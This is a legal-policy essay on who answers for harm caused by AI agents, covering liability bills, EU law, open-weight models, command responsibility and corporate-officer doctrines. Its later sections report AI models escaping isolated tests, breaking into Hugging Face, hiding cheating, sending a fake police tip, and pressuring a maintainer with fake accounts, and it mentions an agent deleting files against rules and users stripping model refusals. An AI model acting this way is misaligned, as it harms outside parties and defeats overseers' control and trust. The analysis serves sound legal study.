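Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft concerns harm done by AI agents. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

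| Question | AI LEAD Act | Draft CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | AI systems as products | Harm caused by AI agents |
| Must the victim prove a fault or defect? | Yes: carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Reasonable care is no defence for the developer |
| How does it treat the developer? | As the main defendant, unless the deployer alone caused the harm | As the party that third parties can sue more easily |
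| Status | Introduced in September 2025 | Discussion draft of October 2026 |

The difference between the AI LEAD Act and Trahan's approach would matter most after an accident that careful testing couldn't have prevented. Under the AI LEAD Act, the victim would still have to prove a defect, and the developer could argue that no reasonable alternative design existed. Under Trahan's approach, the developer would be liable even if it had been careful. Any strict liability rule also has to settle what happens when the operator was careless. If a customer of PocketOS could sue Anthropic without proving fault, Anthropic would want the court to consider Crane's stray token.

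Other proposals divide responsibility differently. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A separate bill by Hawley and Chris Murphy deals with hacking by AI agents. By contrast, a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would give developers immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish key facts about the design, according to PYMNTS. That would do little for a patient who can't judge an AI system's advice, though it would suit a surgeon who is able to judge it.

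### Should a lab answer for uses it didn't choose?

The first argument for making the lab pay is that only the lab can fix the model itself. If a model sometimes ignores a ban on deleting files, thousands of applications inherit the flaw. Their developers can each add a check, but some will forget. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that a company facing liability has a financial reason to look for risks before release.

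Labs also tend to have more money than the start-ups that build on their models. As with employers, that can't justify liability by itself. But if only wrapper makers are liable, many victims will have claims against companies that can't pay.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. When everyone has been careful, negligence leaves the loss with the victim. Strict liability moves it to a company that earns money from every use and can include the cost in its prices.

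However, a lab that sells a general-purpose model can't know what its customers will connect it to. Anthropic had no way of knowing that a file at PocketOS contained a token with unrestricted permissions. Making labs pay for such accidents would raise prices for everybody, including customers who store their tokens securely. Wrapper makers and operators would also have less reason to be careful if they expected the lab to pay. LawAI warned US senators that existing liability law, applied to AI, could "penalize the wrong actors".

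Labs might also draw on an older distinction in communications law, which Schneier recalls, under which a phone company isn't liable for what its callers say but a newspaper is liable for the words it chooses to print. A lab could compare itself to the phone company because its customers decide what to ask. But the comparison is imperfect at best, since the lab's model writes the text and picks the command, which a phone line doesn't do.

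The lab that built the model should answer for behaviour that would be dangerous in most applications and that it could have found by testing the model alone. The company that built the application should answer for dangers that its own combination of instructions, tools and permissions creates. This division is close to the component-parts rule, and it holds each company responsible for problems it could have fixed.

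The PocketOS case shows that the line can be hard to draw. A coding model that runs a destructive command against explicit rules has a flaw that would affect any coding application built on it. But no model follows its instructions every time, and Cursor and Railway both knew that when they let software delete things without a human's approval. If the model breaks such a rule once in a million commands, the fault lies mostly with whoever let a single command destroy a business, but if it does so once in a hundred, the lab has sold a bad component. A court would need test results to tell these cases apart, and the lab usually has the best ones.

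### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far assumes the lab runs the model on its own servers or a partner's. Some labs instead publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately. Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model behind four of the AI agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, is an open-weight model of this kind.

Once a lab publishes a model, it loses most of its control. The lab can't see how people use their copies, and it can't add a filter or switch off a dangerous application. It can release a better version but can't make anyone install it. Users with modest skills can also train a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, which undoes some of the lab's safety work.

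A lab can therefore argue that it resembles someone who publishes a chemistry textbook, and that a stranger who strips out the refusals and builds a tool for fraud has caused the harm. The opposing argument is that a release nobody can undo calls for more care beforehand. A lab knows that it can't recall published weights the way a car maker recalls a faulty model, and that somebody will remove the refusals within days.

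The AI LEAD Act would strengthen that second argument, perhaps unintentionally. Its definition of a developer makes no exception for free releases. A developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change the developer reasonably anticipated doesn't count as a substantial modification. Every lab can anticipate that users will remove a model's refusals, so the lab might remain strictly liable for harm the altered copies cause. The victim would still have to show that the original model was defective when the lab released it.

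The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, and the software's maker is not. A volunteer who publishes a small model as a hobby is clearly exempt. A lab that gives its weights away to attract customers to a paid service looks rather commercial, and courts will have to decide whether it is exempt too.

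The AI Act needs a different test, because retraining a published model may produce a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who makes a model more dangerous this way will almost never become its provider, although a company that uses far more computing power to improve the model might.

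In practice, the victim will often be able to sue only the company that used the model. Under the AI LEAD Act, a US business that runs a foreign lab's model would be liable in the lab's place if American courts could not reach the lab. This would be harsh on a small business that only downloaded the model, but it would also give that business a reason to ask who would pay if the model failed before choosing a free one, which many businesses don't have under current law.

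### The polling-date case

The start-up made the texting assistant that told 40,000 voters the wrong date, and the lab made the model it ran on. If a US court treated the assistant as a product, the start-up would be the maker of the finished product and couldn't escape liability by blaming the model. The lab would be liable only for a defect in the model itself or for substantial help with the assistant's design.

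Suppose the start-up gave the model the correct date and a sub-agent changed it. The voter could call that a defect in the model. The lab would answer that all language models occasionally alter details, and that the start-up had the obvious alternative of putting the date in a template and letting the model write only the greeting. That answer is persuasive, and it leaves the voter with a much stronger case against the start-up than against the lab. The lab's defence would be weaker if its own engineers had recommended letting sub-agents write the whole message.

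Under AB 316, neither company could argue in California that the sub-agent had acted autonomously. The voter might also cite Judge Lin's reasoning about Workday to argue that the start-up was the volunteer's agent. The volunteer let the start-up's software decide what to tell each voter, much as employers let Workday decide whom to reject. However, Lin was interpreting discrimination statutes unrelated to elections.

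The larger difficulty is that a missed vote is neither an injury nor damage to property, so neither ordinary product liability law nor the European directive compensates it. The AI LEAD Act defines harm more widely, to include a "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". Someone who stayed at home on polling day because of a false text could fairly argue that this definition covers what happened to them.

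If that argument succeeded, the volunteer and the party could benefit most. Both count at most as deployers, and neither modified the assistant or deliberately misused it. If the start-up and the lab were in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the claims under the Act against the volunteer and the party. But if the start-up had collapsed and the model came from a foreign lab that ignored the lawsuit, the volunteer or the party, whichever counted as the deployer, would have to answer the claims in the developers' place.

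The EU's AI Act treats software meant to influence how people vote as high-risk if voters see what it writes. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply in December 2027, a start-up that sells a texting assistant for campaigns would have to manage that risk from the beginning. If the start-up instead sells a general customer-service tool and a political party adapts it to win votes, Article 25 could make the party the provider.

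## Command responsibility and the duty to supervise

A general can go to prison for a massacre he neither ordered nor witnessed if he could have prevented it or punished the soldiers and did nothing. Lawyers call this command responsibility, or superior responsibility when they include civilian leaders. It covers war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, so it doesn't apply to a party whose software sent out a wrong date. But judges have spent 80 years working out what a person in charge must know and do about crimes others commit, and some lawyers now want to extend these rules to military AI.

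### What a prosecutor has to prove

Definitions vary between treaties, but Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds three elements in all of them:

- the accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime;
- the accused knew, or had reason to know, that they had committed it or were about to;
- the accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

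Command responsibility requires a superior to have effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent the crimes, punish them or hand the case to the authorities. Someone with no rank may have effective control, and a colonel may lack it if his troops have stopped obeying him.

A commander is liable only for his own failure to act, so one who took every reasonable measure is innocent, however terrible his soldiers' crimes. An employer, by contrast, can be vicariously liable even after taking every reasonable measure. Civil claims for negligent supervision also depend on the supervisor's own failure, but they lead to damages, while a convicted commander may spend decades in prison.

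According to Spadaro, most scholars and judges think that the superior is responsible for the subordinates' crimes, not just for supervising them badly. A court may therefore convict a commander of murder because he carelessly ignored reports of killings. Critics find this too harsh for someone who merely failed to act, and relaxing any of the three elements would make it harsher.

### Yamashita and the duty to control troops

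General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines during the last year of the Second World War. His troops murdered civilians and prisoners. Prosecutors listed 123 acts, one of which was the destruction of settlements in Batangas Province and the killing of more than 25,000 people there. They charged Yamashita with failing to control his men and so "permitting" the atrocities, but didn't accuse him of ordering any of them.

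An American military commission convicted General Tomoyuki Yamashita. In the US Supreme Court's *In re Yamashita* (1946), Chief Justice Stone upheld the charge without weighing the evidence. He held that a commander must take the measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners. He reasoned that if the commander of an invading army could neglect this duty with impunity, the law of war would largely fail to protect them.

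Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, and were now judging him by "the disorganization which we ourselves created in large part". The commission said it had taken these difficulties into account. The United States executed Yamashita on 23 February 1946. According to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*, critics still object to the thin evidence and to the idea that he "should have known".

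Murphy had a good point, because the charge included little about what Yamashita knew or could still do. Later courts have paid much more attention to both.

### How much a superior has to know

In 1977 states wrote command responsibility into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the wording quoted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a superior is responsible if he knew of a breach, or had information that "should have enabled" him to conclude that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit one.

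The first international case on command responsibility since the aftermath of the Second World War concerned Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Zdravko Mucić because he ran the camp in practice, whatever his formal position. Zejnil Delalić, an influential man in the area, faced 11 counts as the camp's alleged superior. The tribunal acquitted him because it found that his influence did not give him command over the camp or its guards, as Newton and Kuhlman (2010) recount in *Why Criminal Culpability Should Follow the Critical Path*.

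On appeal in 2001, the judges refused to impose a general duty on superiors to seek out information. A superior had reason to know only if information available to him put him on notice. An unopened report of beatings on his desk could count against him. If nobody had sent him a report, he wasn't guilty merely because a better commander would have asked for one.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is stricter with military commanders than with civilian superiors. According to *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law*, a commander is liable if he knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", while a civilian superior is liable only if she knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. For civilian superiors, the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute* also requires that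 the crimes concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control.

If an army officer receives 500 reports a day and misses one about a killing, a court could decide that he should have read it. It could hardly decide that a civilian in the same position had consciously disregarded a report she never saw. Managers at AI companies are civilians, and their software produces far more logs than anyone reads, so they would benefit greatly from the civilian standard.

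### Bemba and the remote commander

In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, the leader of a Congolese rebel movement, sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight off a rebellion. The troops murdered, raped and robbed civilians. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Bemba as a military commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. On 8 June 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted him (Mbokani 2018, *The Bemba Appeals Judgment*), by three votes to two.

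Bemba had set up inquiries and put some soldiers on trial, but the trial judges considered these measures inadequate. The majority on appeal thought the trial judges had underrated the limits he faced "as a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country" and had wrongly blamed him for the results of investigations he hadn't carried out himself. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* replies that the trial judges had considered his location several times.

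Two judges in the majority went further and suggested that controlling troops is a job for mid-level commanders. Opinio Juris' *Bemba Acquittal Rests on Erroneous Application of Appellate Review Standard* (2018) objects that this could severely weaken the doctrine for top commanders, and that commanders have modern communications.

Distance should matter only when it limits what someone can do. Bemba couldn't freely question witnesses in another country. A company can often suspend an AI agent on another continent within seconds, so distance would be a much weaker excuse. The company may still be too far from events, however, to know that a message was false.

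### Armed groups without ranks

Many armed groups have no clear chain of command, and Newton and Kuhlman worry that the leaders of these groups escape responsibility because courts look for the habits of a Western army. They imagine two forces. In one, any unit that loses radio contact with its superior must stop fighting and retreat until it restores contact. In the other, the fighters have known each other since birth, and a commander who used his radio in battle would insult his comrades. A court that treated radio contact as proof of control might convict the first force's commanders and acquit the second's, although both forces do what their leaders want.

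Courts can find that someone controlled others without holding rank over them. After the Rwandan genocide, judges held that a local politician had controlled militiamen, largely because the militiamen reported to him daily. Leaders can also exercise control long before a crime. The central committee of Peru's Shining Path told its followers what kind of target to attack and required regular reports, while regional committees chose the specific targets.

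Newton and Kuhlman would therefore hold a leader liable for fielding a force without proper means of discipline if its members then commit crimes. Judges would examine how the leader recruited, trained and organised the force, as well as what he could have done on the day of the crimes. A leader who had set up real safeguards would not be liable if they failed in battle, and prosecutors would have to prove that the safeguards were missing. Newton and Kuhlman argue that Joseph Kony, for example, should answer for organising the Lord's Resistance Army to terrorise civilians, whether or not he knew about the attack on a particular village.

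This would stop leaders from benefiting from disorder they created. However, it comes close to punishing someone for building a dangerous organisation rather than for failing to stop a crime, and it leaves unclear how much discipline would be enough.

The idea is easy to apply to software. An operator that launches 1,000 AI agents without logs, spending limits or an off switch may truly be unable to stop them later, but it is to blame for that because it could have added all three before launch. In a civil case, launching without them would be strong evidence of carelessness.

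### When a state answers for irregular forces

Governments also use armed groups that they don't formally command. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, ruled on American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had paid, trained and armed them and helped to plan operations. The court held that this did not make the contras' abuses American acts, which would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, such as arming the contras and mining Nicaraguan ports.

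The Yugoslav tribunal chose a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslims and Croats. It had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces had been fighting for Yugoslavia, which would make the war international. The judges held that "overall control" is enough for an organised armed group. The state must help to organise or plan the group's military activity, beyond paying for it, but needn't direct each operation. For individuals or a disorganised group, the judges still required specific instructions from the state, or its public approval afterwards.

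| Test | What the defendant must have controlled | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Effective control" in command responsibility | People, whose crimes the defendant could prevent or punish | An individual, in a criminal court |
| "Effective control" in *Nicaragua* | The operation in which the abuse happened | A state |
| "Overall control" in *Tadić* | The group's military activity in general | A state |

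In 2007, the International Court of Justice rejected the looser test for state responsibility in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It found that Serbia had not committed the massacre at Srebrenica, but had broken its own duty to prevent genocide by failing to use its influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders.

By analogy, a lab that only supplies a model would not answer for its customers' acts under either test of state control, because supplying equipment is not enough. A campaign firm that coordinated 100 volunteers' AI agents without approving their messages might have overall control but not effective control of any particular mailing. The Srebrenica ruling suggests it would be more useful to ask whether the firm had a duty to use its influence.

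### The case for "digital subordinates"

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) starts from two systems that Israel's military used in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender scores people by how closely they resemble militants. According to press reports the article cites, Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 men, up to a tenth of them wrongly, and analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was male. The Israeli military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

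Most war crimes require intent and knowledge, but an analyst who approves a wrong name recommended by an AI system may honestly believe it is right. Command responsibility is attractive here because a military commander can be guilty over crimes he should have known his subordinates were committing. Scharf and Bazzy would have courts treat the AI system as a "digital subordinate". The commander would have to make sure that it was properly designed and tested, watch how it performed and step in when it went wrong. He couldn't rely blindly on its recommendations, just as he can't rely on a lieutenant's assurances that way. Since punishing software is pointless, the people responsible for it would be disciplined instead.

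Developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as commanders of the parts of the system they influence. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this approach to strict liability, which would remove the need to prove fault for some of the gravest crimes and require a new treaty that states are unlikely to sign.

Their second route is to treat people who knowingly rely on a dangerous system as accessories to its "crimes". They base this on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had supplied weapons for an attack on a village. But Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, reads the same case as a refusal to convict people who merely foresee and accept a risk. If Zamani is right, the accessory route wouldn't reach most people who use an unreliable system in good faith.

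### Is a weapon a subordinate?

Spadaro argues that a weapon isn't a subordinate, doesn't commit crimes and can't be punished. Any one of these reasons would keep command responsibility from applying directly to software.

In the Bemba case, the trial judges listed signs of effective control over troops. Several have obvious counterparts for an AI agent.

| Sign of control over troops | Possible counterpart for an AI agent |
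|---|---|
| Power to give orders | Writing its instructions |
| Ability to make sure troops obey | Permissions and checks enforced by code |
| Power to send troops in or withdraw them | Starting and stopping it |
| Power to replace or remove people | Switching to another model |
| Control of weapons, equipment and money | Control of its tools, accounts and budget |
| Power to promote or discipline | None that the software would care about |

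Buchan and Tsagourias, whom Spadaro discusses, use such similarities to argue that an autonomous weapon can be a subordinate. Spadaro answers that an army can withdraw or replace any weapon, including a howitzer, which nobody calls a subordinate. Training soldiers also assumes that they have common sense and a basic morality. Spadaro's argument is correct as a reading of the present law, which refers to forces and persons. It is less convincing as a description of current AI agents, which, unlike howitzers, take orders in plain language, fill in what the orders leave out and sometimes refuse.

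The bigger obstacle is the lack of a crime. A superior's guilt depends on a subordinate's crime, and in Spadaro's view that crime must be complete, including the required state of mind. Buchan and Tsagourias think the physical act is enough, and they compare the machine to a human subordinate who has an excuse. If an insane soldier shoots prisoners, a court may acquit him and still convict the officer who knew of his condition and gave him a rifle. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, while a machine can never form a criminal intention. She also wants guilt to still require a blameworthy human act, which seems right for crimes that carry long sentences.

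The same problem can protect a human operator's superior. If the weapon's behaviour surprised the operator, he committed no war crime, so there was no crime for his superior to prevent. Zamani mentions one way round this, proposed by the legal scholar Paola Gaeta. A court could treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary, like a courier who doesn't know that his parcel contains a bomb. The human who sent it would then be the perpetrator, but only if he foresaw what would probably happen.

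Spadaro's argument about punishment is the weakest of the three. She reasons that a superior who cannot punish a machine has no effective control over it. But the trial judges in Bemba's case defined effective control as the ability to prevent crimes *or* punish them, and an operator can prevent an AI agent from acting.

Scharf and Bazzy's wider definition of a commander has problems of its own. A programmer who left the project two years before a strike can't stop it. Most developers are also civilians, so unless a court found that they were effectively acting as military commanders, the prosecution would have to prove that they had consciously disregarded clear information.

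Existing law covers some of the worst cases, because a mistake puts everyone involved on notice. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks imagines a commander who sends out a piloted aircraft and an AI-controlled one, both of which mistake schools for enemy command posts. If the commander knows this and sends both out again, he becomes criminally liable once he could reasonably foresee more unlawful strikes. Spadaro adds that a superior may have to take a faulty weapon out of use until somebody has reprogrammed it.

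Jenks would also prosecute people who tested a weapon, should have known that it might confuse schools with command posts, and failed to limit the risk. Nobody would be guilty of a first mistake that could not have been foreseen. He points out that the law already accepts this when humans make honest mistakes in war, and asks why AI should be different. It probably shouldn't be for criminal punishment, but someone could still have to pay compensation for a destroyed school even if nobody committed a crime.

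### What "punish" could mean for software

An operator can shut an AI agent down, have it retrained or take away its access to tools and data. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon serves retribution, deterrence, incapacitation or rehabilitation, the usual aims of punishment. She is right about retribution and deterrence, but taking away an AI agent's bank password does incapacitate it in the relevant sense, and retraining that removes a dangerous behavior achieves much of what rehabilitation aims for.

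The measures differ in scope. Shutting down one agent leaves every other copy of the model running with the same flaw. Withdrawing access works at once, but only for the operator that does it. Retraining can protect every user of the new version, but usually only the model developer can do it, and fixing one fault may cause another. Deleting the agent and its logs immediately would be a mistake, because investigators will need them.

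A commander who can't punish soldiers himself must report them to someone who can. For software, the equivalent would be to report the failure, with the records, to the lab, the wrapper maker and any regulator. This duty would be useful because even a small operator can easily send a log. People can still be punished in the ordinary way. For example, a firm can discipline the employee who gave the AI agent unlimited access.

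### Company officers who failed to prevent a wrong

Peacetime law also imposes duties to supervise, and a supervisor can be liable under some of them even when no subordinate is guilty. John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its food warehouses, and in January 1972 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about the Baltimore warehouse. Park asked his staff to deal with it. Two months later inspectors found rodents there again.

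In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction under the federal food and drug law. The Court held that an executive is guilty if his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and he failed to do so. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he knew about the violation, though he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives for the same kind of offence after a salmonella outbreak.

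This responsible corporate officer doctrine would suit AI agents in one respect, because it can apply to violations that require no criminal intent. In Park's case, the violation was storing food where rodents could contaminate it. If a statute banned sending voters a false polling date regardless of intent, prosecutors could charge the responsible executive without first finding a guilty person or attributing intentions to software. But courts have mostly confined the doctrine to laws protecting public health and safety, and it would be unfair to punish a manager who knew nothing of the problem and lacked Park's power to fix it.

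Failing to prevent fraud has been a corporate offence in Britain since September 2025. The offence applies to large organisations, meaning those that meet two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Such an organisation is guilty if an "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its customers. Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organisation or on its behalf. The organisation can be guilty without knowing of the fraud, but it has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

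Suppose a large energy company hires an outside sales firm, and the firm's staff lie to pensioners about prices. The company could face an unlimited fine. To defend itself, it would want to show that it had assessed the risk, checked the firm before hiring it, trained the staff and monitored the calls.

The offence is hard to apply if an AI agent tells the same lies. Software can't be an "associated person", because it isn't a legal person. Fraud also requires dishonesty, so an AI agent's false statement isn't fraud unless a human acted dishonestly. A sales manager who knows about the lies and leaves the AI agent running may well commit fraud, and the manager is an associated person. The firm that runs the AI agent may be one too if it makes calls on the energy company's behalf, but a firm that merely sells software to the energy company probably isn't.

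Parliament could close this gap with an offence of failing to prevent certain serious harms by AI agents, using the same defence of reasonable procedures. This would be better than calling software a subordinate. A company would be guilty only if its precautions were inadequate, and nobody would have to ask what the software intended.

### The polling-date case

In the invented case, a party official runs the volunteer programme. Command responsibility can't apply to an election, but its elements are a fair test of whether she deserves blame.

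She has some control over the volunteer but no direct control over the texting assistant. What she knows depends on when voters begin to complain. If 30 complaints about a wrong date are sitting in an inbox she is supposed to check, they would probably count against her under a military standard. Under the civilian standard, they would count against her only if she had seen them, or something equally clear, and chosen to do nothing.

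Once she knows, the reasonable measures are easy to take: order the volunteer to stop, tell the start-up and send a correction. If she does all this within an hour, she has done her duty, even if the start-up ignores her and another 5,000 texts go out. Bemba's acquittal supports her on this point, because a superior who takes reasonable measures is not liable if they fail.

The remaining element of command responsibility is a crime. A volunteer who deliberately let the false texts continue may have committed one, and an official who learned of it and kept quiet would resemble a guilty superior. If no human knew the date was wrong until the voters had read the texts, the official had no crime to prevent.

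The lab can cut off the start-up's access to the model from anywhere, so it can't plead distance as Bemba did. But that power doesn't make the lab the start-up's superior. The start-up is a customer, and the volunteer is a stranger whom the lab can't instruct or discipline.

The lab also probably knows little about the mailing. It may process millions of messages a day, and a wrong polling date is hard to tell from a right one. If a county election office sends the false text to the lab's safety team and the team closes the report without reading it, the lab has been careless. If the team reads the report, confirms the error and leaves the mailing running to keep a customer, the lab's conduct is much closer to conscious disregard.

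A Park-style offence could make the official or a manager at the start-up liable without proof of what either knew, but only if a legislature had made the false text itself a violation. The British fraud offence wouldn't apply, because it concerns money or other property, not a lost vote.

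## Harmful acts that no human intended

Someone who takes another customer's umbrella from a café is a thief if he knows it is hers, but not if he mistakes it for his own. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act, and so do some civil wrongs, such as fraud. An AI agent has no state of mind that the law recognises. If its act would be a crime for a human, and the people behind the agent did not intend it, there may be nobody to convict.

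Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind. A person acts intentionally if they mean to do something, knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing, recklessly if they consciously take an unjustified risk, and negligently if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A company generally has a state of mind only through its people. If its AI agent does something that none of them expected, the company may have been negligent or even reckless, but it is hard to say that the company intended the act.

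In the summer of 2026 this became a practical problem, when AI models under test reached the systems of outside organisations.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI reported that the agents were its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

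Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on the test. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers and says they accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

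Hugging Face hasn't sued OpenAI, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, did on 29 September. LASST argues that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted in Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST wants a court order against further intrusions and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

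California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants the court to order changes at the company, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

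### Anthropic and the British test

Stan reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) that by early August, Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had escaped from tests and breached other organisations. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

In both companies' cases, the developer seems to have been the operator too. The two were separate when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

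This is the clearest example of split principals among the three. A public body set the task and ran the test, but a private company had trained the model. During the test, the model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were off. The institute presumably controlled the internet access, but removing the safeguards would normally require Anthropic's cooperation.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's disclosures | The British test |
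|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the task? | OpenAI | Apparently Anthropic | The institute |
| Who controlled access? | OpenAI | Apparently Anthropic | Probably the institute, with Anthropic's help on safeguards |
| Who disclosed it? | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | Both published accounts |
| Who made amends? | OpenAI tightened its test controls; no known payment | No known payment | No known payment; the institute reported no harm |
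| Was anyone charged or sued? | Two civil suits; no known charges | No known suits or charges | No known suits or charges |

Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

### The US hacking law, element by element

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. One of its central offences is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The attack on Hugging Face easily meets most of that definition.

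| What a prosecutor must prove | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| The defendant is a person | OpenAI is one, because the Act's definition includes companies; an AI agent is not |
| The defendant accessed a computer | The agents did, and OpenAI was running them |
| The computer was a protected one | Practically any computer connected to the internet is |
| The access was unauthorised | Hugging Face had not agreed to it |
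| The defendant obtained information | The agents reached five customer datasets |
| The access was intentional | No known evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it |

OpenAI could argue that it never "accessed" anything, but the Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant would make that difficult. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and its user as the one who entered Amazon's computers. By the same reasoning, OpenAI entered Hugging Face's computers, because it was using the agents.

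The main obstacle to prosecution is proving intent. According to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), the Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

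Other parts of the Act have the same problem. Recklessly causing damage is a crime only if the defendant gained access intentionally. Victims can sue for their losses, but they have to show that the defendant violated the Act, and the Act expressly bars claims for negligently designed software.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that a company can plead ignorance of what its models might do once, but not after several such attacks. His argument is stronger for recklessness than for intention. A farmer who knows his fence is broken and still puts the bull back in the field is reckless about his neighbour's garden, but he doesn't intend the bull to trample it.

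LASST alleges in its complaint that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the attack began, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If OpenAI's staff understood by then that the agents had been getting out, restarting the tests looks reckless, but it wouldn't prove that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

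LASST is suing under California law, which is somewhat easier to satisfy. The state's computer crime statute covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to. LASST also cites AB 316, a state law that stops a company from blaming its software's autonomy. But AB 316 only removes a defence, and LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST must also show that the attack injured it, a claim OpenAI will probably challenge first. As evidence of injury, LASST cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public.

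### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration thinks liability under existing law works better than new rules. Its AI task force warned developers on 9 October that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, according to Eastland. The task force didn't say what would happen to a company that didn't comply. Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

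Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave the fullest version of this argument at a Reuters event on 25 September. He objects to describing AI agents as if they had wills of their own, because he thinks this helps companies avoid liability. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Hennis's *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026) reports that he also said audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrollable systems following instructions someone had given them. He thought the FTC might be able to pursue AI developers with the powers it already has against companies that keep data breaches secret.

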